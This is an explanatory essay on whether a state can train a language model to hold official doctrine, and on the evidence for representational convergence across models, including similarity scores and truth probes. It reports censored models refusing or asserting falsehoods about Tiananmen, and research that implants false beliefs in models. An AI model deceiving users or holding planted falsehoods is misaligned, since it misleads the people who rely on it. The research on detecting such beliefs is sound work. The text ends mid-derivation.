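# Can a state train an AI model to believe its official doctrine? Representational convergence and its limits

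## What would it mean for a model to hold a state's official view of the world?

Many people now ask large language models, computer programs that produce text, the questions they used to take to newspapers, encyclopedias and search engines. Governments that control what newspapers print have therefore taken an interest in the models' output. China's 2023 regulations require the output of public AI services to align with "socialist core values". *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors can use methods that researchers developed for AI safety, cites reports of state intervention or state-aligned models in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, and of pressure from the Trump administration on American companies.

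A state's official doctrine consists of the claims it requires people to affirm in public. Some concern plain facts, such as what happened in a certain city on a certain night. Others concern causes, the meaning of events, or what is good and just. Getting a model to repeat such claims is not especially hard. It is much less clear that a state can make a capable model believe them, and one line of research suggests an obstacle. Separately trained models represent many things in partly similar ways, and in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture that models approach a shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable. If that is right, and doctrine departs from reality, doctrine would seem to have no secure place in a capable model. Whether this follows depends on what it means for a model to hold a view.

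### How a model learns, and what it learns

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two phases of training. In pretraining, the developers feed the model the beginning of a passage, such as an encyclopedia article, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to make the word that actually came next more probable. The developers repeat this over a very large body of text, and nobody marks the sentences as true or false.

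A model at this stage will continue any text, a dissident's memoir as readily as a party editorial. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the most common method, the model generates several answers to the same question, people rate them, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Ball and Hackemann point out that whoever writes the rating instructions decides what the assistant will say, and that a censor can use the method as easily as anyone else. They rank the ways a state can intervene by how deeply each affects the model. Filtering the pretraining text changes what the model learns. Post-training has a lasting but shallower effect, which further training or clever prompting can undo. Hidden instructions added once the model is in use have the most superficial effect.

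The model computes a long series of intermediate results as it turns text into probabilities. A representation is one of these results, the list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes for an input such as a sentence. A representation matters mostly for its position relative to others. A model may give two sentences about floods similar vectors and place a sentence about tax law far from both. Researchers often read these vectors with a probe, a simple classifier they train to recover some property of the input (its subject, its grammatical number, perhaps its truth) from the vector alone.

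The term "world model" is harder to pin down, and people use it for quite different things. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner that receives camera images of a living room. The robot's network uses a model of the room if it has an internal state from which a simple function can read the robot's position on a floor plan, and if it computes the robot's movements from that state. Accurate behaviour is not enough. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table, and it would be odd to say that this program has a model of the game. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) similarly requires that the internal representation causally contribute to the model's predictions.

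Training on prediction alone can give a model an internal representation of the world. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) recounts the standard demonstration, in which researchers trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello without ever showing it a board. Probes could still read the contents of each square from the network's internal state. When the researchers altered that state to flip a square, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

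Othello is a simple world of sixty-four squares. Below, "world model" is used more loosely to mean what a model has learned about how things are and uses to predict and reason, as distinct from what it says when asked. A general language model's world model is likely to be patchy. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews evidence that language models learn geographical coordinates and some basic physics, but also that they lose track in causal reasoning over several steps and do worse when the structure of a problem changes. A model may therefore know where Beijing is but have only a weak grasp of why a government fell.

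### Refusing, reciting and holding

On the night of 3 to 4 June 1989, the Chinese army cleared Tiananmen Square in Beijing of pro-democracy demonstrators, and soldiers shot and killed many civilians in the surrounding streets. Suppose, to simplify, that official doctrine includes the claim that the army restored order after a riot and killed no peaceful demonstrators. A state could want any of three things from a model here.

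A state might want a model that is asked what happened at Tiananmen to decline to answer or change the subject. Or it might want the model to give the official version, that the army put down a riot and reports of a massacre are false. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from Chinese developers frequently refuse, deflect or assert falsehoods when asked about Tiananmen, the Falun Gong religious movement or the Uyghurs of Xinjiang. The models also sometimes correctly answer a question that they usually answer falsely, which hints that they contain more than the official answer. The user learns nothing from a refusal and something false from the official version, but this report calls both output conformity, meaning that the model says what doctrine requires, or declines to contradict it, whatever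 its world model contains.

The third possibility is that the model holds the official version and reasons from it. Such a model will give a low number when asked to estimate how many people with gunshot wounds Beijing's hospitals admitted that week, even if nobody has mentioned the massacre. One question that Casademunt and colleagues asked their models was about the symbols people in China use to remember the event, including candles and the image of a man in front of a column of tanks. A model that merely recites the official version could deny the killings in one answer and explain the candles correctly in the next, whereas a model that held it would need another explanation for the candles, such as a foreign campaign that misled the people who light them.

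This contrast suggests practical tests of whether a model holds a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) devised such tests for false facts they had implanted in models. One of these facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the true figure is 350.

- The model must use the claim across contexts. Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven, a task that never raises the question of baking temperatures as such.
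- It must draw inferences from the claim. They asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how long ovens last, which depends in turn on how hot they run.
- It must keep the claim under challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, and in another test a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

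They also compared the internal representations of implanted claims with those of true ones. This provides a different kind of evidence from behavioural tests, because a model could in principle pass every such test and still represent an implanted claim differently from a true one.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a weaker, behavioural definition adopted from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so, or says things consistent with it, when directly asked. This definition is sensible for many purposes, but it would be useless here. A model that always recited the official version of 1989 would count as believing it, which would leave no way to ask whether a state can get more than recitation.

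### Why "belief" is only a convenient word

None of this implies that a model is conscious or feels convinced. "Held belief" is shorthand for a claim that the model uses across contexts, reasons from, and keeps when someone questions it or shows it contrary evidence. The term is useful if it helps predict what a model will do next, which researchers can test by experiment.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single number, a degree of belief, could explain all of a model's answers about the same unknown. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and pairs of conditions in social science experiments. For each case they asked about the same unknown in sixteen ways, including as a request for a probability, as a bet, and as a decision with stated penalties for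 error. For the most capable models, the number inferred from one group of answers predicted the others with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Weaker models were much less coherent. Smolin and Wilder say explicitly that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

Their result does not apply directly to censored models. Presumably no developer had trained the models to give a prescribed answer about a particular kidney patient, whereas a censored model may have learned a prescribed answer about 1989 that is unconnected to the rest of its behavior. But the method suggests checking whether the model's answers to direct and indirect questions about the event fit one underlying belief.

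Two things complicate any such test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is often unclear whether a model following instructions is lying, playing a role or temporarily believing something else, because a prompt can sometimes appear to change what the model believes. A model told to answer as a patriotic historian might be doing any of these. Beliefs can also shift within a single conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then stated was associated with which reasoning came before. So one conversation in which a model defends the official version is weak evidence that the model believes it. A belief that would interest a state has to recur in new conversations that begin without any prompting towards it.

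### The convergence argument

The case against a model that sincerely holds a false doctrine can now be stated as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A capable model must predict well, across a wide range of text and tasks.
2. Good prediction over such a range forces models towards similar and accurate representations of the world.
3. Official doctrine contains factual claims that are false.
4. Therefore a capable model will represent those claims as false, even if it recites them.

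The conclusion rules out only the third of a state's possible aims in the Tiananmen example, a model that reasons from the official version. A state may still be able to train a model whose outputs conform to that version.

Pretraining rewards a model for guessing the next word and never for being right about the world, but Herrmann and Levinstein think a model might still track the truth as a means of predicting well. They compare this to evolution, where natural selection favoured human beings who left descendants, and human beings came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Huh and colleagues give a reason why different models should arrive at the same representation. Fewer representations serve a thousand tasks than serve ten, so each further task narrows the choice, and they suppose that what remains at the end is a model of whatever produced the data. In the case of 1989,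 memoirs, diplomatic cables, casualty lists and the biographies of dismissed officials all bear traces of the same night. On this account, a model that has to predict all of them does best with a representation of what happened that night.

But party newspapers are text too. To predict the next line of an editorial on the "riot", a model must represent the official version well. Training on both accounts therefore favors a model that represents both and can predict which kind of author will give each one. Nothing in the training procedure labels either account as true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a related difficulty in looking for truth inside a model: on the sentences available for testing, "true" tends to coincide with other properties, such as being accepted by most Westerners. A probe that seems to show that a model represents the official version as false may have detected only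 that the model represents it as a minority opinion.

The argument thus works only if the model falls back on one particular account when a prediction depends on what happened and knowing who is speaking doesn't help. This is more plausible for some claims than for others. A model that relied on a denial that soldiers shot anyone would make errors in many contexts, because a great many other documents contradict the denial. But a model could accept a false claim about what one official said to another in a closed room and still predict almost as well, since almost no other documents conflict with it.

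Huh and colleagues define convergence in terms of the similarity structure of representations, meaning which inputs a model places near which others. Two models could agree closely on this over thousands of inputs and still differ on whether a given sentence is true. A general tendency towards similar representations therefore does not by itself determine what a model holds about any single fact, and doctrine often concerns single facts.

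The argument might also fail if a state controls the training data. Huh and colleagues concede that two models cannot converge on the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but still to reflect those biases, and more accurately. A state that controls what its models are trained on might therefore be able to determine what they believe. It may not even need to control all of the data. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* reports that state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects for publication, has already spread across the web and into training datasets.

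A popular argument related to convergence depends entirely on where a model's training text comes from. In *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that Chinese models "think like Westerners", and that censoring them on a few issues of Chinese politics will not change this. He attributed it to their training on largely Western sources and, very probably, on the outputs of American models. Huh and colleagues instead propose that models converge because their data reflect the same reality. If Cowen's explanation is right, a government with enough text of its own could train a model with a different outlook. On Huh and colleagues' view, such a model would still drift towards the same picture of the world as other models as it grew more capable, so long as its training text carried enough information about the world.

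Finally, some doctrines surely contain false factual claims, but that does not establish how much of a doctrine consists of them. Hospital records could refute the claim that the army killed no peaceful demonstrators. The claim that order matters more than the right to protest is a value judgement, and it is not obvious that any amount of predictive skill would push a model towards accepting or rejecting it. The Taiwanese computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, quoted in Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, expects models everywhere to reflect the values of the culture that made them, in the West and the Islamic world as much as in China. A state whose doctrine consisted mostly of value judgements could accept the convergence argument in full and give up very little of that doctrine.

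## What is the evidence that separately trained models come to represent things alike?

According to the convergence argument, good prediction forces models towards similar and accurate representations. Researchers can test for similarity directly by giving the same inputs to networks that different teams trained separately and measuring how alike the resulting vectors are. Much of this work compares image models with text models, which is a demanding test because a photograph of a flooded street and a sentence about it have no raw data in common. The results depend a good deal on how researchers measure similarity, and in 2026 several teams reached different conclusions about largely the same models.

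### How to compare two models

Comparing two models' vectors number by number would be pointless. One model may use 768 numbers for each sentence and another 4,096, and even where the lengths match, the seventh number in one model has no particular relation to the seventh in the other. Researchers therefore compare how each model relates the inputs to one another. For each model they compute a kernel, a table with one entry for every pair of inputs. Huh and colleagues define the entry as the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

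K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's vector for input i. If all the vectors have the same length, a larger entry means the model represents the two inputs as more alike.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) uses only part of this information. For each of the n inputs, list the k other inputs that model A places closest to it, and the k that model B places closest. Count how many inputs appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over all inputs:

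mKNN(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole table. Centring first removes the effect of each model's average vector. CKA then treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA(A, B) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

K and L are the centred kernels of the two models, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's vectors or multiplying them all by a constant does not change the score, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025).

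A toy example shows how much the two scores can differ. Suppose two very simple models each represent a sentence as a single number, and we give both models two sentences about floods, two about tax law and two about football.

| | Floods | Tax law | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |
| Model B | 0, 1 | 20, 21 | 10, 11 |

In both models the nearest neighbour of every sentence is the other sentence on the same subject, so mKNN with k = 1 is a perfect 1. CKA, which compares the overall layout, is only about 0.25, because model A places football far from floods and model B places it halfway. After centring (subtracting the mean, 10.5), the kernel entry for the first flood sentence and the second football sentence is −10.5 × 10.5 = −110.25 in model A and −10.5 × 0.5 = −5.25 in model B.

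Another test, called model stitching, checks whether one network can use another's representations. The researcher runs the early layers of one network, passes the result through a small connecting layer, and lets the later layers of a second network finish the task. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) keep the connecting layer very simple, so that it can line up the two representations but cannot do much of the task itself. They measure the stitching penalty, which is how much higher the stitched network's error is than that of the network that supplied the later layers.

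Huh and colleagues review several successful stitching experiments. In one, researchers joined a vision model trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and the combination still performed well. Others connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the pair could answer questions about pictures. A third group got an encoder trained in English to work with a decoder trained in French, without training any connecting layer.

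However, a successful stitch is weaker evidence than it looks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found with small image networks that they could feed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer had learned to produce a representation that differed from the one the second network normally receives but happened to give similar results.

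### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and training images. They grouped the models by performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks and computed mKNN within each group on Places-365, a collection of photographs of places. Models that did well had similar representations, while those of models that did badly varied much more.

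They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. They measured how many of an image's nearest neighbours in the vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Language models that shared more neighbours with a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

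The highest score in the comparison of language with vision was 0.16 out of a possible 1. With k = 10, this means that an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among the ten nearest in the other. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, since there were 1,024 pairs of images and captions to choose from, so the agreement is real, though most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences between the models. Some of it probably arises because captions leave out much of what is in an image. When they varied the length of the captions, the more detailed ones gave higher scores.

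The choice of score also mattered from the beginning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues reported only a very weak trend when they used CKA, even among models that process the same kind of data.

### Why might models converge?

Huh and colleagues propose three causes. One, which the convergence argument already relies on, is that training on many tasks narrows the choice of representations. More training data has the same effect, because every passage is one more thing to predict. Huh and colleagues add that predicting the next word is itself a large collection of tasks. A model that can continue a recipe, a court judgment and a proof in geometry has had to learn quite different things.

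Capacity is another reason for models to converge. Suppose that one representation is best for predicting text. Small networks may be unable to compute it and may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation, even if their designs differ.

However, a large network can also fit the same data in many more ways than a small one, which would seem to leave more room for differences. Huh and colleagues therefore need their last cause, simplicity bias. Training tends to find simple solutions, partly because developers often penalise complicated ones and partly because of how networks learn even without such penalties. Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency grows with network size. If so, large networks will find the same few simple solutions among the many possible ones.

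All three causes are plausible, but the measurements above cannot separate them, because more capable models tend to be larger and to have trained on more data. Huh and colleagues also mention a more mundane explanation, which is that developers prefer systems that resemble human beings and design them for the same hardware. The three causes would explain only why models reach the same representation, not why that representation is one of reality. For that claim, Huh and colleagues rely on a derivation that starts from which observations occur together and holds only under idealised conditions.

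Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested the effect of a shared task more directly. They trained small networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope moved by a robot. The networks had the same design and task, but each took its input from a different ready-made vision model. Any resemblance between two networks might have come from the vision models. But neighbour overlap usually fell between the vision models and the first stage of training, then often rose as training continued, so learning to predict seems to have created some similarity of its own.

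One network showed no clear convergence with the rest. Its visual input came through ResNet, a vision model with an older design than the others, and Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the lack of convergence to that difference. The network was also the worst at planning in four of the five environments, so the cause may instead be that it learned the task less well. Either way, training on the same task did not guarantee a shared representation within the training time they allowed.

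### How much similarity would chance produce?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how high the scores would be for models with nothing in common. For CKA, the answer depends on the models' width d, the number of coordinates in each vector. Even when two sets of random vectors are unrelated, each coordinate in one set will have a small accidental correlation with each coordinate in the other, and CKA in effect adds up the squares of these correlations. For two models of width d and n inputs, the sum is on average d²/(n − 1). After CKA's normalisation, the chance score is of order d/n.

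Because stronger models are usually wider, CKA could rise with model size even if the models were not becoming more alike. In Gröger and colleagues' replication of the language-vision comparison, which used the same 1,024 pairs, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. Width does not affect the chance level of mKNN, which is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 pairs.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should correspond to which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing two 12-layer models produces 144 scores, while comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model produces 768. If the scores are due to chance, the highest of 768 will tend to be higher than the highest of 144. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the effects of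 depth and width compound.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a single procedure, which they call null calibration.

1. Compute the usual score with each image paired with its own caption, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image has a random caption, and repeat the entire computation, including the search. Do this many times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
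4. Convert the original score s into a calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

Shuffling breaks only the correspondence between images and captions and leaves every vector unchanged. Any score that remains must come from width, depth or other features of the models taken separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one has a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. The large model looks more similar to the vision model before calibration, but after it both score about 0.14.

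Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's quality from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. The other global measures they tried, which also depend on the layout of all the inputs at once, lost their trends too. For mKNN, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A further test suggested that the models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

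They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge towards shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbours. The toy example above shows that models can have the same neighbours without having the same overall layout.

The finding about neighbours looks solid, but the negative finding about global layout is less secure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a trend by itself. The threshold for such a maximum rises with a model's effective dimension (roughly, how many independent directions its vectors spread over), so larger models can face a higher threshold. In the LLaMA family, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to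 −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of individual models, without considering what any two models shared. When they chose a layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Bangachev and colleagues raise a different objection, that some of the greater similarity between wide models may be real and not produced by chance. A wider model has more room to keep its features apart, so they interfere less and the structure that models share shows more clearly. I would not count this against the shuffling itself, which uses the real vectors and doesn't assume they are random.

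### Which features of the layout do models share?

CKA and mKNN differ in both their scope and their use of distance. CKA takes in all the inputs and depends on the distances between them, while mKNN depends only on which inputs are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences with a global measure that does not depend on exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the points into one network. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

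On the same 204 pairs of models, this score behaved almost exactly like mKNN, with a rank correlation of 0.968 between the two. After calibration, it was above chance for every pair and generally rose with model capability. Next, You and colleagues gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. When a mismatch of about 1 per cent cut a link's weight to 37 per cent, less than 6 per cent of the original agreement remained, for both neighbours and trees. They acknowledge that a stricter standard inevitably lowers agreement, but the rise with capability also flattened, which is more informative. They conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

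The evidence for the global half of this conclusion is weaker than it seems. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. In the toy example, three of the five links in each model's tree join the two sentences on a subject, and the other two connect different subjects. The models share only the first three, so their trees overlap by 60 per cent even though they arrange the subjects differently. In the real models, links between nearest neighbours made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. The other shared links were more numerous than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these links increased with model size.

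In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may just be the other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more images and captions. For one vision model and one language model, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, the two models may have different but equally sensible neighbours, such as another car photographed from the same angle for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car from any angle for the language model.

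When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1 per cent of the collection, the score remained stable as the collection grew. Shi and colleagues therefore regard the collapse as at least partly an effect of scale, because with k fixed, the score measures agreement over shorter distances in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues' main point that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly but organise the finer detail differently still holds. The effect of scale also means that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' study was fairly coarse. Koepke and colleagues report that alignment, which had risen as language models improved, levels off for recent models.

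### What about two models that both read text?

For a state training a language model, similarity to other language models matters more than similarity to vision models. The evidence for similarity among language models is also stronger. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged their collection, agreement between models that process the same kind of data stayed stable, unlike agreement between vision and language models.

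*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that translates between the vectors of different text encoders, which are models that turn a passage into a single vector. The system never sees the same passage encoded by both encoders. It learns to map each encoder's vectors into a common space and from there into the other encoder's space. In one test, the researchers tried to match each translated vector to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. The correct candidate ranked first 99 per cent of the time, and its average rank was 1.19. The average rank was about 4,169 for a naive baseline, roughly what guessing would achieve, and about 2,774 for a standard method of matching two clouds of points.

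Huh and colleagues had predicted that convergence would make such translation possible. Without matched pairs, the system must rely almost entirely on the shapes of the two clouds of vectors, so its success suggests that these encoders share more of their overall layout than the comparisons of vision with language would indicate. However, the test passages came from the same collection as the training passages, and Koepke and colleagues object that such successes come from restricted settings. Encoders trained on very different bodies of text would be a harder test.

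Bangachev and colleagues build on the linear representation hypothesis to suggest what text and image models might share. Under this hypothesis, a model's vector for an object is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its attributes. The vector for a fire engine might combine vectors for vehicles, red things and emergencies. If two models represent the same attributes but weight them differently, the same objects will tend to be neighbours in both models but at different distances, which is the pattern Gröger and colleagues found.

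To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for the rewritten vectors than for the originals, especially between models that process different kinds of data. The few exceptions were mostly among models that process the same kind. This is only suggestive support for the account, because the models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models, and sparse autoencoders have known defects.

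Their experiment with common English words is more relevant to language models. They divided words into groups of 500 in order of frequency and measured how closely language models and text encoders agreed on the neighbours of the words in each group. Agreement was higher for frequent words, and it declined roughly as it would if each model were estimating a word's position from a limited number of examples. The pattern persisted when they compared only words of the same part of speech. Single words are very different from political claims, but the result suggests that a high average score could hide weaker agreement on whatever the training text seldom mentions.

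### What are the shared representations about?

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the more basic objection that even perfect similarity between two models would not determine what their representations represent. They draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. The state correlates just as well with "dog, or horse in poor light" as with "dog", so correlation alone gives no reason to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse case is a mistake.

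Similarity scores therefore have the same limitation as probes for truth, which may detect only what most people accept. Two models might both place a sentence about the 1989 shootings in Beijing close to sentences about other massacres. That position might encode the killings themselves or only the word "massacre" that foreign newspapers use for them, and the score would be the same either way.

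According to one influential view in philosophy, what an internal state represents depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how a model uses a representation to carry out a task. Stitching does this to a limited extent, since it tests whether later layers can use what they receive, but Hernandez and colleagues' result shows that they can sometimes use an unfamiliar representation. Landau and Keren think the current evidence is compatible with the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

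The evidence now supports a narrower claim than the one Huh and colleagues proposed. Among the models compared so far, the more capable ones share more neighbours than chance can explain. This agreement is coarse between vision and language models and may have stopped growing, but it appears to go further between models that read text. Models agree much less on distances, and researchers dispute whether they also converge on a global layout. These findings partly support the convergence argument's premise that models become similar, but they don't show that models become accurate, because every score compares one model with another. Two models that had learned the same falsehoods could score as highly as two that had learned the truth.

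## What does a similarity score say about agreement on a particular fact?

A similarity score is very weak evidence about agreement on any particular fact, because it averages over every input in the sample, and a state's doctrine may conflict with other accounts on only a few of those inputs.

### How little five disagreements change the score

Suppose two models represent the same 1,000 statements identically, except for five about June 1989, which have completely different neighbours in the two models. Model A might place a statement about soldiers firing on a crowd among reports of other massacres, while model B places it among famous hoaxes. With k = 10, the mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) falls for three reasons.

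- The five statements have no neighbours in common across the two models, so each loses its full score of 1. That is a loss of 5 points.
- The five statements are also neighbours of other statements. The 1,000 lists have 10,000 places in all, so an average statement fills ten of them and the five fill about 50. In model B those 50 lists have a different tenth neighbour, and each loses a tenth of a point, or 5 points together.
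- In model B the five statements turn up in about 50 other lists, where each displaces a neighbour that the models would otherwise share. That costs another 5 points.

The total loss is about 15 points out of 1,000:

mKNN ≈ (1,000 − 15) / 1,000 = 0.985

More generally, if m of n statements are contested and m is small, the score falls to about 1 − 3m/n. This estimate doesn't depend on k, because a larger k puts each contested statement on more lists but makes each place count for less. The calibration that Gröger and colleagues introduced makes almost no difference, because it removes agreement due to chance, which accounts for only about 0.01 here. CKA would not help much either, because only about 1 per cent of the entries in each model's kernel involve a contested statement.

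The score for the same two models also depends on which statements the researcher includes. It would be about 0.93 with the five contested statements and only 195 others, exactly 1 with none of the five, and 0 if averaged over the five alone. Huh and colleagues used photographs of places and captions from Wikipedia, which presumably contained few claims that any government disputes.

The example also assumes that a disagreement changes a statement's neighbours, which it may not. "Soldiers shot civilians in Beijing" and "Soldiers did not shoot civilians in Beijing" have the same topic and nearly the same words. Two models might both place these sentences side by side, close to other sentences about 1989, even if one represents the claim as true and the other the denial. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) studied true and false sentences about cities, animals, chemical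 elements and similar subjects. The two directions that best separated true from false accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the raw vectors. Sentences are therefore neighbours mostly for reasons other than their truth, and two models could disagree on all five facts with hardly any change in mKNN.

### Different neighbours, same facts

A low score is equally poor evidence that two models disagree about facts. One model might group statements about cities mainly by country and another mainly by sentence form, yet both might represent every city's location correctly. Two models can also agree on which items belong together but differ on the distances between them, as You and colleagues found. Bangachev and colleagues suggest this may be because the models weight the same attributes differently, which wouldn't mean that either has its facts wrong.

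The geometry can change even within a single model. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, usually read a model's vector at the full stop that ends a statement. When they read it at the last word instead, the vectors sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false. Both readings came from the same trained model, so the difference did not reflect a change in what it had learned.

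### How a truth probe works

To learn about a single fact, researchers need a measurement that gives a separate result for each statement, such as a truth probe. Marks and Tegmark began with simple statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, about where a city is, which of two numbers is larger, or what a Spanish word means. They gave true and false examples to LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded a vector for each.

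The researchers ran an experiment to choose where to read the vector. The model had to label the statement that Chicago is in Canada as true or false. They replaced its internal vectors, one at a time, with the corresponding vectors from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the vectors at the end of the sentence moved the model's answer towards "true", which suggests that those vectors carry information about the statement as a whole.

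The simplest probe, the mass-mean probe, needs only two averages. If μ⁺ is the average vector of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, the truth direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe scores a new statement with vector x by subtracting the overall average and taking the inner product θ · x. A high score means the statement lies towards the true end. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares this method with three others, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The choice of method matters, but the choice of training statements matters at least as much.

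The direction transfers surprisingly well. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only on number comparisons classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The probes were not simply detecting probable text. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Across such negated statements, truth and probability were negatively correlated (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations), and a probe trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance.

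Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They added the direction they had found with affirmative and negated statements about cities to the vectors of false statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the answers 85 per cent of the way to the confidence the model showed for true statements. A direction derived from probable text moved them 70 per cent of the way, even though it was a poor guide to truth. The experiment shows that the direction affects the model's answers, but not that it encodes only truth.

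### Why negation misleads a probe

Early truth probes failed on sentences containing the word "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of probes trained by other researchers fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions. The general truth direction, g, points from false to true in every kind of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, s, does so in affirmative sentences but points from true to false in negated ones. If m is the average vector for the topic and sentence form, the vectors are approximately as follows.

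| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | m + g + s | m − g − s |
| Negated | m + g − s | m − g + s |

A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a direction proportional to g + s. Among negated sentences, the difference between true and false is 2(g − s). The probe therefore separates them by an amount proportional to

(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

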